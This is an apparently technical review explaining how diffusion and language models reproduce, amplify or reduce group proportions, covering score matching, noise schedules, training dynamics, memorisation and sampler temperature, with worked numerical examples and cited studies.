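The choice of sampler probably reduced the shifts reported for the diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues tried two samplers on CelebA and used the one with the smaller shifts for their main experiments. The averages of 0.71 and 3.25 points therefore don't apply to every sampler that could be used with the same network.

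Because their three CelebA runs generally agreed, Zhang and colleagues used a single run for their other experiments. They therefore did not measure how much the rankings by size and model type vary between runs. These rankings may also depend on when training stops, since the 64-channel model's average shift grew after 300,000 steps while its image score barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues caution that the small shifts may occur only in unconditional models trained on CelebA and DeepFashion. They note that CelebA's curated photographs and yes-or-no labels leave out much of the ambiguity of real faces. They also warn against taking their results as evidence that algorithmic bias is unimportant.

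## Why diffusion models can recover group proportions

The large diffusion model that Zhang and colleagues trained on CelebA shifted the frequency of clear-cut attributes by less than one percentage point on average. That accuracy is puzzling because a diffusion model learns only the score, the direction in which an example becomes more probable. If two groups are well separated, the score of the clean data is almost the same whether they split 70/30 or 50/50, so a method that learned only this score could not recover the split.

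### Why the clean score hides the proportions

Suppose each training example is a single number. Group A forms a bell curve around +5 and group B forms one around −5, both with a standard deviation of 1. If A's training share is t, the score at a point x is

score(x) = −x + 5 × (2r(x) − 1),

where r(x) is the probability that an example found at x belongs to A:

r(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − t)/t) × e^(−10x)).

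The share t affects the score only through r. Near +5, the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻²², so r is almost exactly 1 for any ordinary value of t and the score points to the centre of A. Near −5, r is almost exactly 0 and the score points to the centre of B.

The share affects the score noticeably only near the midpoint. At x = 0, r equals t, so the score is 0 for an even split and +2 for a 70/30 split. Going from 50/50 to 70/30 moves the point where r crosses one half from 0 to −0.085 and changes nothing else about r. But only about three examples in a million lie within half a unit of the midpoint, so a training set of ordinary size has almost no examples there to learn from. Averaged over the data, the squared difference between the 50/50 and 70/30 scores is about 0.000002, compared with about 1 for the squared score itself.

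The score is the slope of the log density. Making group A more common multiplies the density around +5 by a constant. This raises the log density by the same amount everywhere in that region, so the slope doesn't change.

Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities*, described this weakness in score matching, which fits a model by comparing its score with that of the data. They call the method "completely blind" to the relative sizes of separated groups. They also derived the fitted ratio of A to B for a simplified case of their own kind of model, which is not a diffusion model. The ratio is approximately e^(c(t − ½)), where t is A's share of the data and c depends on the number of dimensions and two model settings. For a 70/30 dataset, c = 1 gives a split of 55/45 and c = 20 gives 98/2. Whether the model reduces or amplifies the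 skew therefore depends on a value unrelated to the groups.

Dennehy and colleagues showed how this affects generation by sampling from two widely separated bell curves. Langevin sampling, which follows the clean score while adding fresh noise, did not give the two groups their correct relative sizes even after a very long run. Diffusion sampling recovered the correct sizes, whether it used the exact score or a trained network.

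### How noise reveals them

A diffusion model learns the score at every noise level, and the groups overlap once there is enough noise. Many diffusion models also shrink the data as they add noise, which keeps the overall spread steady. When a fraction m of the original signal remains, the bell curves in the example are centered at ±5m and still have a standard deviation of 1. The score formula then holds with 5m in place of 5 and 10m in place of 10.

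| Signal remaining | Centres of the groups | Average squared difference between the 70/30 and 50/50 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ±5 | 0.000002 |
| 60% | ±3 | 0.003 |
| 40% | ±2 | 0.027 |
| 20% | ±1 | 0.052 |
| 10% | ±0.5 | 0.028 |
| 2% | ±0.1 | 0.002 |

With 20% of the signal left, the difference is more than 20,000 times as large as for clean data. Many noisy examples could now have come from either group, so the best estimate of the clean example depends on how common each group is. With 2% left, the two curves nearly coincide and the difference shrinks again.

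The training set contains the group proportions as counts of examples, and noise adds no information to them. The clean score does not depend on these proportions because the groups do not overlap. Noise makes the groups overlap, so the proportions affect the slope of the log density, which is the score. Dennehy and colleagues prove, in a model where one observes the score with some error, that no processing of the clean score can recover the information in the scores at intermediate noise levels.

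The sum over all noise levels connects diffusion training to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum likelihood training minimises. Luo and Hashemi (2026), in *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression*, use an identity that links the two. In the example, a model with a 50/50 split has a divergence from the 70/30 data of

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.082.

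Adding up the squared score differences over the whole noising process, in equal steps of ln(m), gives the same 0.082. If the groups move further apart, the clean score's contribution shrinks towards zero, but the total hardly changes because the difference appears at a higher noise level. Practical training losses weight the noise levels differently, which changes how much a wrong proportion increases the loss, but a perfect fit still requires the right proportion.

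Luo and Hashemi study data in which each response follows one of two opposite linear trends, in unknown proportions. They prove that an estimate based on the whole noising process becomes as precise as maximum likelihood in large samples. But at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the proportions vanishes as the trends move apart.

Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer (2026), in *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation*, reach a similar conclusion for two bell curves with known centres. Their guarantee for an estimate from the clean score weakens as the curves move apart. The guarantee for the diffusion-based estimate avoids this if the noising process runs long enough. In the table's example, a process that stopped with 60% of the signal left would miss nearly all of the difference. Both papers concern statistical estimates of a proportion,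 though, and neither counts the samples a trained generator produces.

During generation, the score at intermediate noise levels determines which group each starting noise value ends up in. With one-dimensional data and a deterministic sampler, points never overtake each other, so an exact score must send the lowest 30% of starting values to B and the rest to A. This puts the boundary at −0.52, compared with 0 for an even split, so the score for the 70/30 split sends starting values between −0.52 and 0 to A instead of B. Once the groups have separated again, the remaining steps only need to produce a good A or a good B. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) develops a theory of this behaviour in image models, where features such as the class of the image emerge within narrow intervals of the sampling process.

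This also helps to reconcile the theory with a paper that still describes score-based training as blind to proportions. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) compares mixtures in which one group's share ranges from 20% to 80%, and shows that their scores are nearly identical at a low noise level. Its goal is to learn the density itself, up to a constant, in order to reweight samples or combine models. This requires the relative heights of the two groups to be right even at low noise, where the score barely depends on them. By the time a sampler reaches low noise, it has already passed through the noise levels where the groups overlap, so it can produce them in the right shares even if the density that the same network assigns to clean data is wrong. To correct the density, the paper adds a second loss that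 trains the network to recognise the noise level an example came from.

### From an error in the score to an error in the share

Real networks learn the score only approximately, so the practical question is how large an error in the share a given error in the score permits. Dennehy and colleagues answer it with a *sensitivity index*. Let loss(g, t) be the squared difference between the scores of two mixtures, one with weight g and one with the true weight t, averaged over the noisy data and over the noising process. The index is

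index(t) = the smallest value of loss(g, t) ÷ (g − t)² over all g.

A high index means that any wrong weight causes a noticeable error in the score. The definition immediately gives a bound:

(g − t)² ≤ loss ÷ index.

The squared error in the mixture weight is therefore at most the loss divided by the index. Here, "loss" means only the part that training could still remove. Training software displays a higher loss, because even an ideal network cannot recover a clean example exactly from a noisy one. The bound also holds for the displayed loss, but it is then usually too loose to be useful.

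The bound is informative only if the index is not close to zero. Dennehy and colleagues prove that the index stays above a positive constant for two spherical Gaussians of equal width under a standard noise schedule. This constant depends on the distance between the centres, the true weight, the range of candidate weights and the schedule. It does not depend on the number of dimensions, because the two scores differ only along the line joining the centres.

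They also calculated the index numerically for centres nine standard deviations apart. The paper's text gives a value of at least 0.37 for every mixture weight, but a figure caption gives 0.27. The caption places the minimum at an even split. Calculating the index there directly from its definition gives 0.34 or 0.37, depending on how the noise levels are weighted, so the text is probably right.

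With a loss of 0.001 and an index of 0.37, the squared error in the weight is at most 0.001 ÷ 0.37 = 0.0027, so the weight is off by at most 5.2 percentage points. A 70% majority would come out between about 65% and 75%. The caption's index of 0.27 would widen the margin to 6.1 points. Because the bound limits the square of the error, narrowing the margin requires a much smaller loss. With an index of 0.37, guaranteeing a margin of one percentage point would require a loss of 0.000037.

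The proven formula is far weaker than the numerical index. For a 70% majority, candidate weights between 10% and 90%, and the paper's usual schedule, the formula gives about 0.0015. With that value, a loss of 0.001 would allow an error of 82 percentage points, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem proves that the sensitivity stays above zero, but the useful error margins come from the numerical calculation.

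Even these margins offer little protection to a small group, since an error of 5.2 points could wipe out a minority of 5%.

In high dimensions, the bound also requires more accuracy than it first appears to. The index stays the same as the number of dimensions grows, while the average squared score is roughly equal to the number of dimensions. The six-block model of Hakemi and colleagues lost 12.8 points of its male share. In the bell-curve example, a loss of only 0.006 could produce an error of that size. In ten dimensions, that loss is less than a thousandth of the average squared score. For a small colour image, 64 pixels a side, with 12,288 values, it is about half a millionth. A network could therefore have an excellent overall loss and still get the proportions badly wrong, if its small error lay along the line between the groups.

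The bound also assumes that the network has learned the exact score of a mixture with a different weight. Real networks can make other errors, such as blurring one group. Dennehy and colleagues cite earlier results that cover arbitrary errors. These show that a sufficiently accurate score brings the distribution of samples close to the data's in total variation, which is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. A sample belonging to group A is such an event, so the group's share of the samples must also be close to its share of the data.

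### Ones, eights and a rushed noise schedule

The *noise schedule* determines how quickly noise rises during the noising process. It affects the index because the index averages over that process. If a schedule passes quickly through the noise levels where the groups overlap, those levels get little weight and the index falls roughly in proportion. The standard linear and cosine schedules both spend a usable part of the process at those levels, though at different points.

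Dennehy and colleagues tested the effect by distorting these schedules. In the simpler test, they generated samples from a mixture of two ten-dimensional bell curves with a mixture weight of 0.6, using the exact score and 100 steps. As the index fell, the estimated weight drifted further from 0.6 and varied more. The centres and shapes of the two groups stayed accurate throughout.

For the other test, the team used the ones and eights in MNIST. An autoencoder compressed each image to 12 numbers. The team trained a diffusion model on these codes, with ones making up 40% of the data, and decoded its output into images. A classifier then sorted the decoded images by digit.

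With the ordinary linear schedule and 100 steps, the estimated weight had a relative error of 1%, or about 0.4 percentage points. Sampling noise alone could produce that gap even in 10,000 images, so the model's share was indistinguishable from its training share at that sample size. The team then kept the trained network and changed only the sampling schedule. When the index was a tenth of its original value, the relative error rose to 31%, or 12.4 points, although the digits looked about as good as before.

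The 31% is a relative error with no sign, so it fits two different outcomes. If the share of ones fell, it went from 40% to about 28%, and the share of eights grew from 60% to about 72%, which is amplification. If the share of ones rose, it reached about 52%, and the minority became the majority. Dennehy and colleagues call the effect "mode amplification", but they use the phrase for any group whose share grows while another's shrinks, so we can't tell from it which outcome occurred.

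The theory does not predict a direction either, because the index and the bound both use the squared error. The one-dimensional example with a 70/30 split shows that rushing through the overlap can push the share either way:

- A sampler might jump from pure noise straight to the network's estimate of the clean example. From pure noise, the best estimate is the average of the training data, 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = +2, whatever the starting value. That point is on A's side of the boundary, so any further steps lead to A, and the generated share of A is 100%.
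- A sampler might instead work correctly until the groups stand at ±1 and then switch to the clean score without moving the points in between. Everything to the right of −0.085 then becomes an A. That includes 86% of the points that came from A and 18% of those from B, so the generated share of A is 66%, a reduction.

Real samplers take less extreme steps, but the direction of the error can depend on the sampler, as it did for Roos and colleagues.

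The experiments support the link between the schedule and the share better than they support the bound. The bell-curve test used the exact score, so the loss was zero and the bound would allow no error. Errors still arose because the sampler took too few steps where the groups overlap, and the bound does not cover errors from finite steps. If a schedule passes through the overlap ten times faster, only a tenth as many of its 100 equally spaced steps fall there. The digit test changed the schedule only after training, so it also does not show whether a network trained on a rushed schedule would learn the wrong proportions.

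Measuring the index on real data also takes a lot of work. Dennehy and colleagues trained separate diffusion models on mixtures from 20% to 80%, in steps of two percentage points, and compared their scores. This requires group labels and control over the proportions, so the method cannot check an unlabelled photo collection. For the digits, the index was about five times as high as in the bell-curve example. Because the bound applies to the squared error, the bound on the error in the weight shrinks by a factor of only about 2.2, not five as the paper states.

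A residual network of depth eight reproduced the 40/60 split, so depth alone need not amplify a skew, although generating 12-number codes is much easier than generating faces. If the theory also holds for faces, the deep U-Nets of Hakemi and colleagues must have had either a less accurate score at the noise levels where male and female faces overlap or a sampler that took too few steps through those levels. One could separate these explanations by comparing the shallow and deep networks' errors at each noise level, then resampling from both with more of the steps in the overlap.

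## When during training the proportions are learned

A network learns the score faster at some noise levels than at others, so each group's share of the generated images can change as training continues. Stopping early, to save computing time or to keep the model from copying its training images, might therefore produce a different split between groups than training to the end.

### An 80/20 mixture over a million steps

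In *Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn*, Klinger, Urfin and colleagues (2026) tracked the proportions of generated samples during training. Their data formed two bell-shaped clusters in 64 dimensions, with 80% of the examples in one cluster. They trained each network for a million steps, and at intervals they generated 50,000 samples and counted those on the majority's side of the midpoint between the clusters. With that many samples, the 95% interval around an 80% share is about ±0.4 percentage points.

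The team compared two *weightings*, which set how much each noise level counts in the training loss. The first is uniform and counts all times in the noising process equally. The second imitates flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion training. In flow matching, the network learns the velocity that carries noise to data, and the loss in effect puts more weight on high noise. The team kept the network, the noising process and the sampler the same.

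With the uniform weighting, the fraction on the majority's side went through three stages:

1. It rose early, while the samples still formed a single cluster.
2. Once two clusters appeared, it moved to an almost even split.
3. It then climbed to 80% and settled there before the million steps were over.

With the flow-matching weighting, the network learned where the clusters were and how common each was at the same time.

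The early rise doesn't measure group shares, because the generated samples had not yet separated into groups. A single bell curve with the same mean and spread as the 80/20 data would put about 77% of its samples on the majority's side. An attribute classifier that has to choose between two groups could give similarly misleading shares for the blurred images of a barely trained model.

A model stopped at the even split would give the majority little more than half of the samples, far less than its share of the training data. The published error bands cover only sampling error, so it is uncertain how long this stage lasts in other runs.

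### Why the clusters can appear before their proportions

To separate the groups, a network has to find the *direction* that runs from one cluster's centre to the other's. It also has to learn the imbalance. Both enter its estimate of the probability r that a noisy example belongs to the majority:

r = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(s + b))).

Here s measures how far the example lies towards the majority's side, and b encodes the split. For 80/20 data the correct b is ½ × ln(0.8/0.2), or 0.69, while a network that uses an even split has b = 0. The next table shows how this difference affects a typical minority example in 64 dimensions.

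| Signal remaining | s | r with b = 0 | r with b = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | −23.5 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 12.5% | −1 | 12% | 35% |

As with the bell curves at ±5, the split matters only where noise makes the groups overlap. Training with 61% of the signal left therefore teaches the network the direction, because a wrong direction makes the estimate worse, but leaves b at its starting value. Training with 12.5% left also corrects b. Physicists call this noise level the *speciation* point, because it is where a sample's group is settled during generation.

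Klinger and colleagues derived this behaviour for a small network built around the exact formula, then checked it with 20 training runs per setting in 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The network learned the direction but kept its estimate of the majority's share at 50% when they trained it only at a low noise level, and it learned the direction and the share together when they trained it only at speciation. In both cases, the number of steps needed grew in proportion to the number of dimensions.

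Ordinary training mixes all noise levels. The model learns the direction from every level at which the clusters are distinct, but it learns the proportions only from levels near speciation, so it can learn the direction first. The flow-matching weighting reduces the delay in learning the proportions by giving more weight to levels near speciation. In 64 dimensions, it multiplies the loss by about 8 at speciation and by about 2 where 61% of the signal remains.

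An earlier paper, Aranguri and Insulla's *Phase-aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2024), analyzed what a small network learns at each noise level from two clusters of unequal size but equal spread. Given unlimited data, the settings it learns at high noise depend on the clusters' shares of the data but not on their spread, while at lower noise they depend on the spread but not on the shares. As the number of dimensions grows, the high-noise phase shrinks toward zero as a fraction of an ordinary schedule, so Aranguri and Insulla stretched it to fill half of theirs.

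### Threes and sixes

Klinger and colleagues also trained image networks on 5,918 sixes and 1,479 threes from MNIST, again an 80/20 split. They ran diffusion training and flow matching five times each, for 10,000 steps. At each checkpoint they classified 5,000 generated images with a network trained on equal numbers of the two digits.

Under flow matching, the fraction of sixes rose to 80% as the digits became sharper. The timing was much the same under diffusion training, so the delay seen in the artificial clusters did not clearly reappear. The team calls the comparison inconclusive. They attribute this to threes and sixes being less separated than the clusters, which leaves a narrower range of noise levels where the digit is obvious. The two methods also differed in their samplers and in other ways.

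The optimiser may matter too. The networks for the artificial clusters used plain gradient descent, whereas the digit networks used AdamW, which enlarges the updates of parameters whose gradients are small. A parameter like b, which gets only a weak signal from most noise levels, could therefore be learned sooner with AdamW.

On this evidence, a digit model stopped once its images are sharp should already produce digits in roughly the proportions it would reach with full training. This may not hold for every attribute. On CelebA, Zhang and colleagues found that many attribute shares settled before 300,000 steps, but the share of young faces kept fluctuating.

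Another digit experiment by Klinger and colleagues points to one reason for such differences. They tinted threes and sixes red or green at random and varied the strength of the tint. The network learned the colours later when the tint was weaker, with the onset varying almost tenfold. The digits emerged at nearly the same time regardless of tint strength. Red and green were equally common, so the experiment didn't test whether a skew survives, but it suggests that a model may still be learning a subtle attribute when the rest of the image looks finished.

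### Class variance and class size

A model must also learn how the members of each group differ from one another. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* found that a class's variance usually affects this learning more than its size does.

The analysis uses a *random-features model*. Its first layer combines the values of a noisy example in thousands of fixed, random ways to produce features, and its last layer turns these features into a score. Only the last layer is trained, so the whole course of training can be solved mathematically. After training time τ, a pattern of features with strength λ has been learned in proportion to 1 − e^(−2λτ), so stronger patterns are learned sooner. The examples again form bell-shaped clusters, but each cluster can have its own variance, centre and share of the data.

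The team tracked the model's error on fresh examples from each class. They counted a class as learned when this error was lowest, and as memorised when overfitting had pushed it back up to its starting value. When two classes were the same size, the model learned and memorised the one with twice the variance first. A class's share of the data and the position of its centre had smaller effects, though a strong imbalance could reverse the order.

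A much simpler model helps to explain why. Close to the clean image it is obvious which class an example belongs to, so the remaining task is to fit the score within each class. For a bell curve with variance v, that score is a straight line with steepness 1/v. Suppose that the classes have variances of 0.5 and 0.25, so that they need a steepness of 2 and 4, and that the model must use a single value for both, starting from 0. If the classes share a centre, training raises the steepness towards 1 divided by the average variance:

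| Share of the varied class | Final steepness |
|---|---|
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 3.3 |

In every row, the steepness rises past 2 during training, so the model's best fit to the varied class comes early, even when that class is a 20% minority. Class size affects only the steepness at which training ends. The random-features model is more flexible than this one, so a strong imbalance can reverse the order in which it fits the classes.

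A scarce class takes longer to learn because it contributes less to the average loss, but the model memorises it sooner because there are fewer examples to fit. Adjusting the class sizes so that both classes are learned at the same time therefore widens the gap between their memorisation times. It would also change each class's share of the training data, and so the share that a faithful model reproduces.

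For very small groups, the analysis predicts another delay, during generation. The signal that must remain for the model to detect a class is roughly proportional to 1 ÷ √share. A 30% class needs about 1.5 times as much signal as a 70% class, a difference the theory treats as negligible in high dimensions, but a 1% class needs about ten times as much as a 99% class. The small group could lose share if samples had already settled into the majority class before the model could detect the smaller one, but the paper does not calculate generated shares.

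### Which clothes a network copies first

The team tested the order of memorisation on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They paired sneakers, the class with the lowest pixel variance, with each of the nine other classes. For each pair, they trained diffusion models for about four million steps on 8,000 images, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were sneakers. They generated 500 images at each of 32 checkpoints.

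A generated image counted as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. The team recorded when a third of each class's generated images were copies. Every class except trousers reached this point before sneakers, and the lead tended to be longer for classes with more variance. When the class paired with sneakers made up more of the data, its lead generally shrank, as the theory predicts. A model trained on 3,000 images from CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, also memorised cars, the higher-variance class, before deer.

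Merger and Goldt (2026) reach a similar result in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* by analysing the spacing of the training images. In their theory, a model copies in regions where the expected number of training examples within a certain distance is below one, and it generates new images where that number is large. Examples are farther apart when a class is more varied or has fewer examples, so both conditions encourage copying. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, more varied classes were also memorised more strongly.

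These experiments measure copying, which need not change the generated share.

### Predictions for a 70/30 dataset

Together, the two 2026 analyses predict different outcomes for a varied minority, such as many kinds of bag, and a uniform one, such as near-identical sneakers. The table compares each minority with a majority of the opposite kind.

| 30% minority | Its share if training stops early | When the model learns its details | When the model copies it |
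|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 30%, or closer to 50% | Probably before the majority's | Before the majority |
| Uniform | 30%, or closer to 50% | After the majority's | Probably after the majority |

The first two columns are untested predictions for image models. The share column extends the result for artificial clusters with equal spreads to groups with unequal spreads. It assumes that the groups are well separated and that the network initially treats them alike. A share near 50% is more likely under a uniform weighting, and only if training stops soon after the two groups appear.

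"Probably" marks the cases where variance and scarcity have opposite effects. A varied minority's variance speeds up learning and its small size slows it, but at 30% the effect of variance should usually be larger. For a uniform minority, both factors delay learning.

The Fashion MNIST models, whose 75/25 splits are close to 70/30, give some support to the copying column. The more varied class generally led sneakers by the most when it was the minority. Its lead was shorter when sneakers were the minority, but variance still strongly influenced the order.

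If these predictions hold, stopping training early could make a uniform minority look underrepresented even when the model generates it often enough, because its images would still be poor and a classifier might assign many of them to the majority. After a long training run, a varied minority could keep its 30% share even if most of its images were copies.

The Fashion MNIST models could provide a first test of the share column. The team sorted the generated images by class using classifiers with a balanced accuracy above 97%, but published only the memorisation results. Counting the classes at each checkpoint would show whether the split starts near 50/50 and moves towards 75/25. With 500 images, the 95% interval around a 75% share is about ±4 points, narrow enough to detect a change of that size.

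## Sampling settings that raise or lower the majority share

Group shares can still change after training ends. Roos and colleagues both amplified and reduced group imbalance with the same trained diffusion models by changing only the sampler's settings.

### A majority within each class

In these experiments, the user requests a class, such as a digit or an age group, and the training data is skewed in a second attribute that correlates with the class. Biased MNIST gives every digit a usual background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. In one version, 90% of the images have their digit's usual colour, and the rest have another digit's colour. In BFFHQ, a dataset built from FFHQ, most young faces are women's and most old faces are men's.

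Roos and colleagues request the same number of images from each class and report the fraction that show the attribute usually paired with the class. This *aligned share* can change while a group's overall share stays the same. Suppose that 95% of the young faces in a dataset are female, 95% of the old faces are male, and the two ages are equally common, so women make up half of the dataset. A model that generates equal numbers of young and old faces, but only young women and old men, raises the aligned share to 100%, while women still make up half of its output. The overall share can also change while the aligned share stays the same. If 99% of the generated young faces are female and 91% of the old ones are male, the aligned share is still 95%, but the overall share of women rises to 54%.

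The paper gives BFFHQ's training share as 95% in its description of the data and as 99.5% in some captions. These may be two versions of the dataset, since the 99.5% figure appears only with an older sampler. A generated share of 97% would be amplification if the training share was 95%, but reduction if it was 99.5%.

For the digits, a simple program found the nearest background colour. For faces, the team discarded images without a clearly visible face, then asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, whether the person was male. If a sampler setting makes faces of one gender unclear more often than the other, this filter could change the measured share.

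### More steps and more noise

The main sampler comes from *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022). At each step, it can add fresh noise to the image before removing a larger amount. A setting called *churn* controls how much noise it adds, and at 0 the sampler is deterministic.

On Biased MNIST with a 90% training share, the aligned share was below 90% with few sampling steps and above 90% with many. BFFHQ showed the same pattern. In Multi-Color MNIST, each half of the background has its own colour. The left colour matched the digit in 90% of the training images and the right colour in 70%. Both aligned shares rose with the number of steps and with the churn, so the effect does not require an extreme skew.

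The size of the effect is less certain. The paper reports that changing only the number of steps moved the aligned share between 46% and 74% in one experiment, but the plot's caption gives a training share of 99.5%. With only two classes, a fall from 99.5% to 46% would be extraordinary, since random choice would give 50%. The range would fit a training share of 70%, which the paper uses for another figure, so the caption may be wrong.

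With no added noise, the number of steps made almost no difference in these small models. The formula for the added noise helps to explain why. At each step, the 2022 sampler multiplies the noise level by 1 + c, where

c = the smaller of (churn ÷ number of steps) and 0.414.

The cap of 0.414 prevents the sampler from adding more noise than the image already contains. Several of the experiments set the churn to 80. If the sampler adds noise at every step, this gives:

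| Steps | c at each step | Sum of c over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.414 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.414 | 21 |
| 100 | 0.414 | 41 |
| 200 | 0.400 | 80 |
| 400 | 0.200 | 80 |

Up to 193 steps, each extra step adds fresh noise, so an experiment that appears to vary only the number of steps also varies the total amount of noise.

The effect of fresh noise also depends on when it is added. Noise levels in this sampler fall from 80 to 0. On Biased MNIST, fresh noise added above level 40 or below level 5 had little effect on the aligned share. In the images the team tracked, the final background colour often became predictable at about level 15. Noise thus seems to change the share only around the time the colour is being determined, which fits Li and Chen's theory that features emerge within narrow intervals. The team did not repeat this check on faces.

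Roos and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and between 6 and 250 sampling steps. The male share rose from 94.9% at 6 steps to 98.7% at 250, so women's share fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The 95% intervals are about ±0.6 points at 6 steps (5,990 images counted) and ±0.9 points at 250 (673 images), much smaller than the change. The team did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in the training data, so this result does not show whether the model amplified or reduced the imbalance. An automatic score of image quality levelled off while the male share was still rising, which suggests that a moderate number of steps could preserve a larger share of women with little loss of quality.

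This rise occurred without added noise, unlike the rise in the small models. Guidance, which Stable Diffusion normally uses, might make its output more sensitive to the step size, but the experiment does not separate the effects of guidance and step size.

### Do coarse steps help rare samples?

Roos and colleagues suggest that a sampler with few steps makes numerical errors early on, which push images off their usual paths and towards rare outcomes, and that later steps then repair the images. Their results with deterministic samplers count against this, because those samplers also make larger errors when the steps are coarser, yet the aligned share in the small models hardly changed. Khilar even found that coarse steps roughly doubled the class imbalance of a model trained on small photographs, and Dennehy and colleagues found that they can distort mixture weights even when the score is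 exact. A simpler explanation for the small models is that a sampler with few steps adds noise fewer times.

To explain the effect of noise, the paper proposes that it makes images jump between paths, and that jumps from the minority to the majority are more likely than the reverse. This difference alone does not produce amplification, because minority images must switch at a higher rate just to keep the split unchanged. Suppose 70% of the unfinished images are heading for group A and the rest for group B, and noise switches 3% of the As to B and 7% of the Bs to A. Then 2.1% of all images move in each direction, and the split stays at 70/30.

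A's share changes only if the number of As switching to B differs from the number of Bs switching to A. If 10% of the Bs switched at each dose instead of 7%, repeated doses would bring A's share towards 10 ÷ (10 + 3), or 77%. If only 5% did, A's share would fall towards 63%. More doses bring the share closer to its limit, which could explain why the number of steps matters only when there is noise.

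With an exact score and small steps, the flows balance at the training share. Errors in the learned score can upset that balance. The 2022 paper suggests that trained networks may remove slightly too much noise because their estimates lean towards the average. In a skewed class, the average lies closer to the majority, so each round of adding and removing noise could turn some minority images into majority ones. Neither paper tests this explanation on group shares.

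The 2022 paper reports that heavy churn can oversaturate colours, and colour defines the groups in Biased MNIST. The effect on that dataset could therefore be just a colour shift. BFFHQ shows a similar trend with groups defined by gender, which is important evidence against this explanation.

### Temperature and the sharpening rule

In language models, one sampling setting follows an exact rule. The model gives each possible next token, a word or part of a word, a probability. A *temperature* T raises every probability to the power k = 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the first one's new share is

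p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares each option's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. A 70/30 split therefore becomes 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, against 16%, because squaring turns odds of 7 to 3 into 49 to 9. A temperature above 1 brings the two shares closer together.

| Original majority | T = 2 (k = 0.5) | T = 0.5 (k = 2) | T = 0.2 (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
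| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| 70% | 60% | 84% | 99% |
| 95% | 81% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

As the temperature T approaches 0, sampling approaches *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks its most probable option. *Transcendence* (2024) compares low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the experts whose work the model learned from. Such a vote improves answers when most experts are right, but it also removes minority answers that the user may want to keep.

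The rule is exact when each group corresponds to a single token, but a group may include several. Lowering the temperature favours the most probable token, which may not belong to the largest group. Suppose group A corresponds to one token with a probability of 40%, and group B to three tokens with 20% each. At T = 0.5, A's weight is 0.4² = 0.16 and B's is 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so A's share rises from 40% to 57% and A becomes the majority.

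*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes the same problem in tests that compare a correct answer with one wrong answer. If the wrong answers take many forms, the correct answer can be more probable than each of them even when the model gives half of its probability to wrong answers.

A direct test of temperature would train a language model on a controlled split and count its outputs at several settings. Krestnikov's experiments also come close to this. The models learned from mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when both solutions had the same length, so it nearly reproduced the even split. But the study compares probabilities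 and does not count samples at different temperatures, so it does not test whether the sharpening rule holds for a skew learned in training.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) compares the share of toxic text in a model's training data with the share in its output. Toxic text made up 23% of the training data but only 14.5% of the output when the model used *beam search*, which looks for the most probable sequence, so beam search amplified the non-toxic majority. Output from *nucleus sampling*, which draws at random from the more probable tokens, stayed closer to the training data.

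### How the rule fares across whole texts

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) measured how temperature affects LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which starts with a blanked-out text and fills in its words over several steps. LLaDA wrote short stories about people in 60 occupations. The team compared the share of women in the stories with the model's own probability that the main character would be a woman, and used the comparison to estimate the power k that best described the sampler's effect.

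The comparison covers two ways of deciding which words to keep at each step. An "identity-blind" sampler chooses the positions to keep regardless of the words drawn there. A "peeking" sampler, LLaDA's default, draws a word for every blank and keeps the most probable ones, so it often discards an unlikely word and draws again.

| Temperature | Rule for a single choice, k = 1/T | Measured k, identity-blind | Measured k, peeking |
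|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.81 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.73 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.43 |

With the identity-blind sampler, k fell as the temperature rose, as the rule predicts, but it stayed below 1/T. The character's gender depends on many word choices, so a rule for one choice need not hold for the whole story. The model also filled in two tokens at a time. When it filled in one at a time at T = 1, k was 1.01, which means the output almost exactly matched the model's own probabilities.

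The peeking sampler raised the majority share at every temperature. At T = 1, its k of 1.73 would raise an option's share from 70% to 81%. The order in which LLaDA filled in the words also shifted the stories towards men. The model's own probability for a female manager was 66%, but the sampler reversed that majority at the default settings, and 21% of the stories had one.

Pooling different prompts can hide sharpening. Che, Haque and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model that writes one token at a time. Women were the main characters in 78.6% of its stories at T = 1 and 81.7% under greedy decoding. For a single prompt, greedy decoding always gives the same story, so the share of women is either 0% or 100%. When averaged across many occupations, these extremes largely cancelled out.

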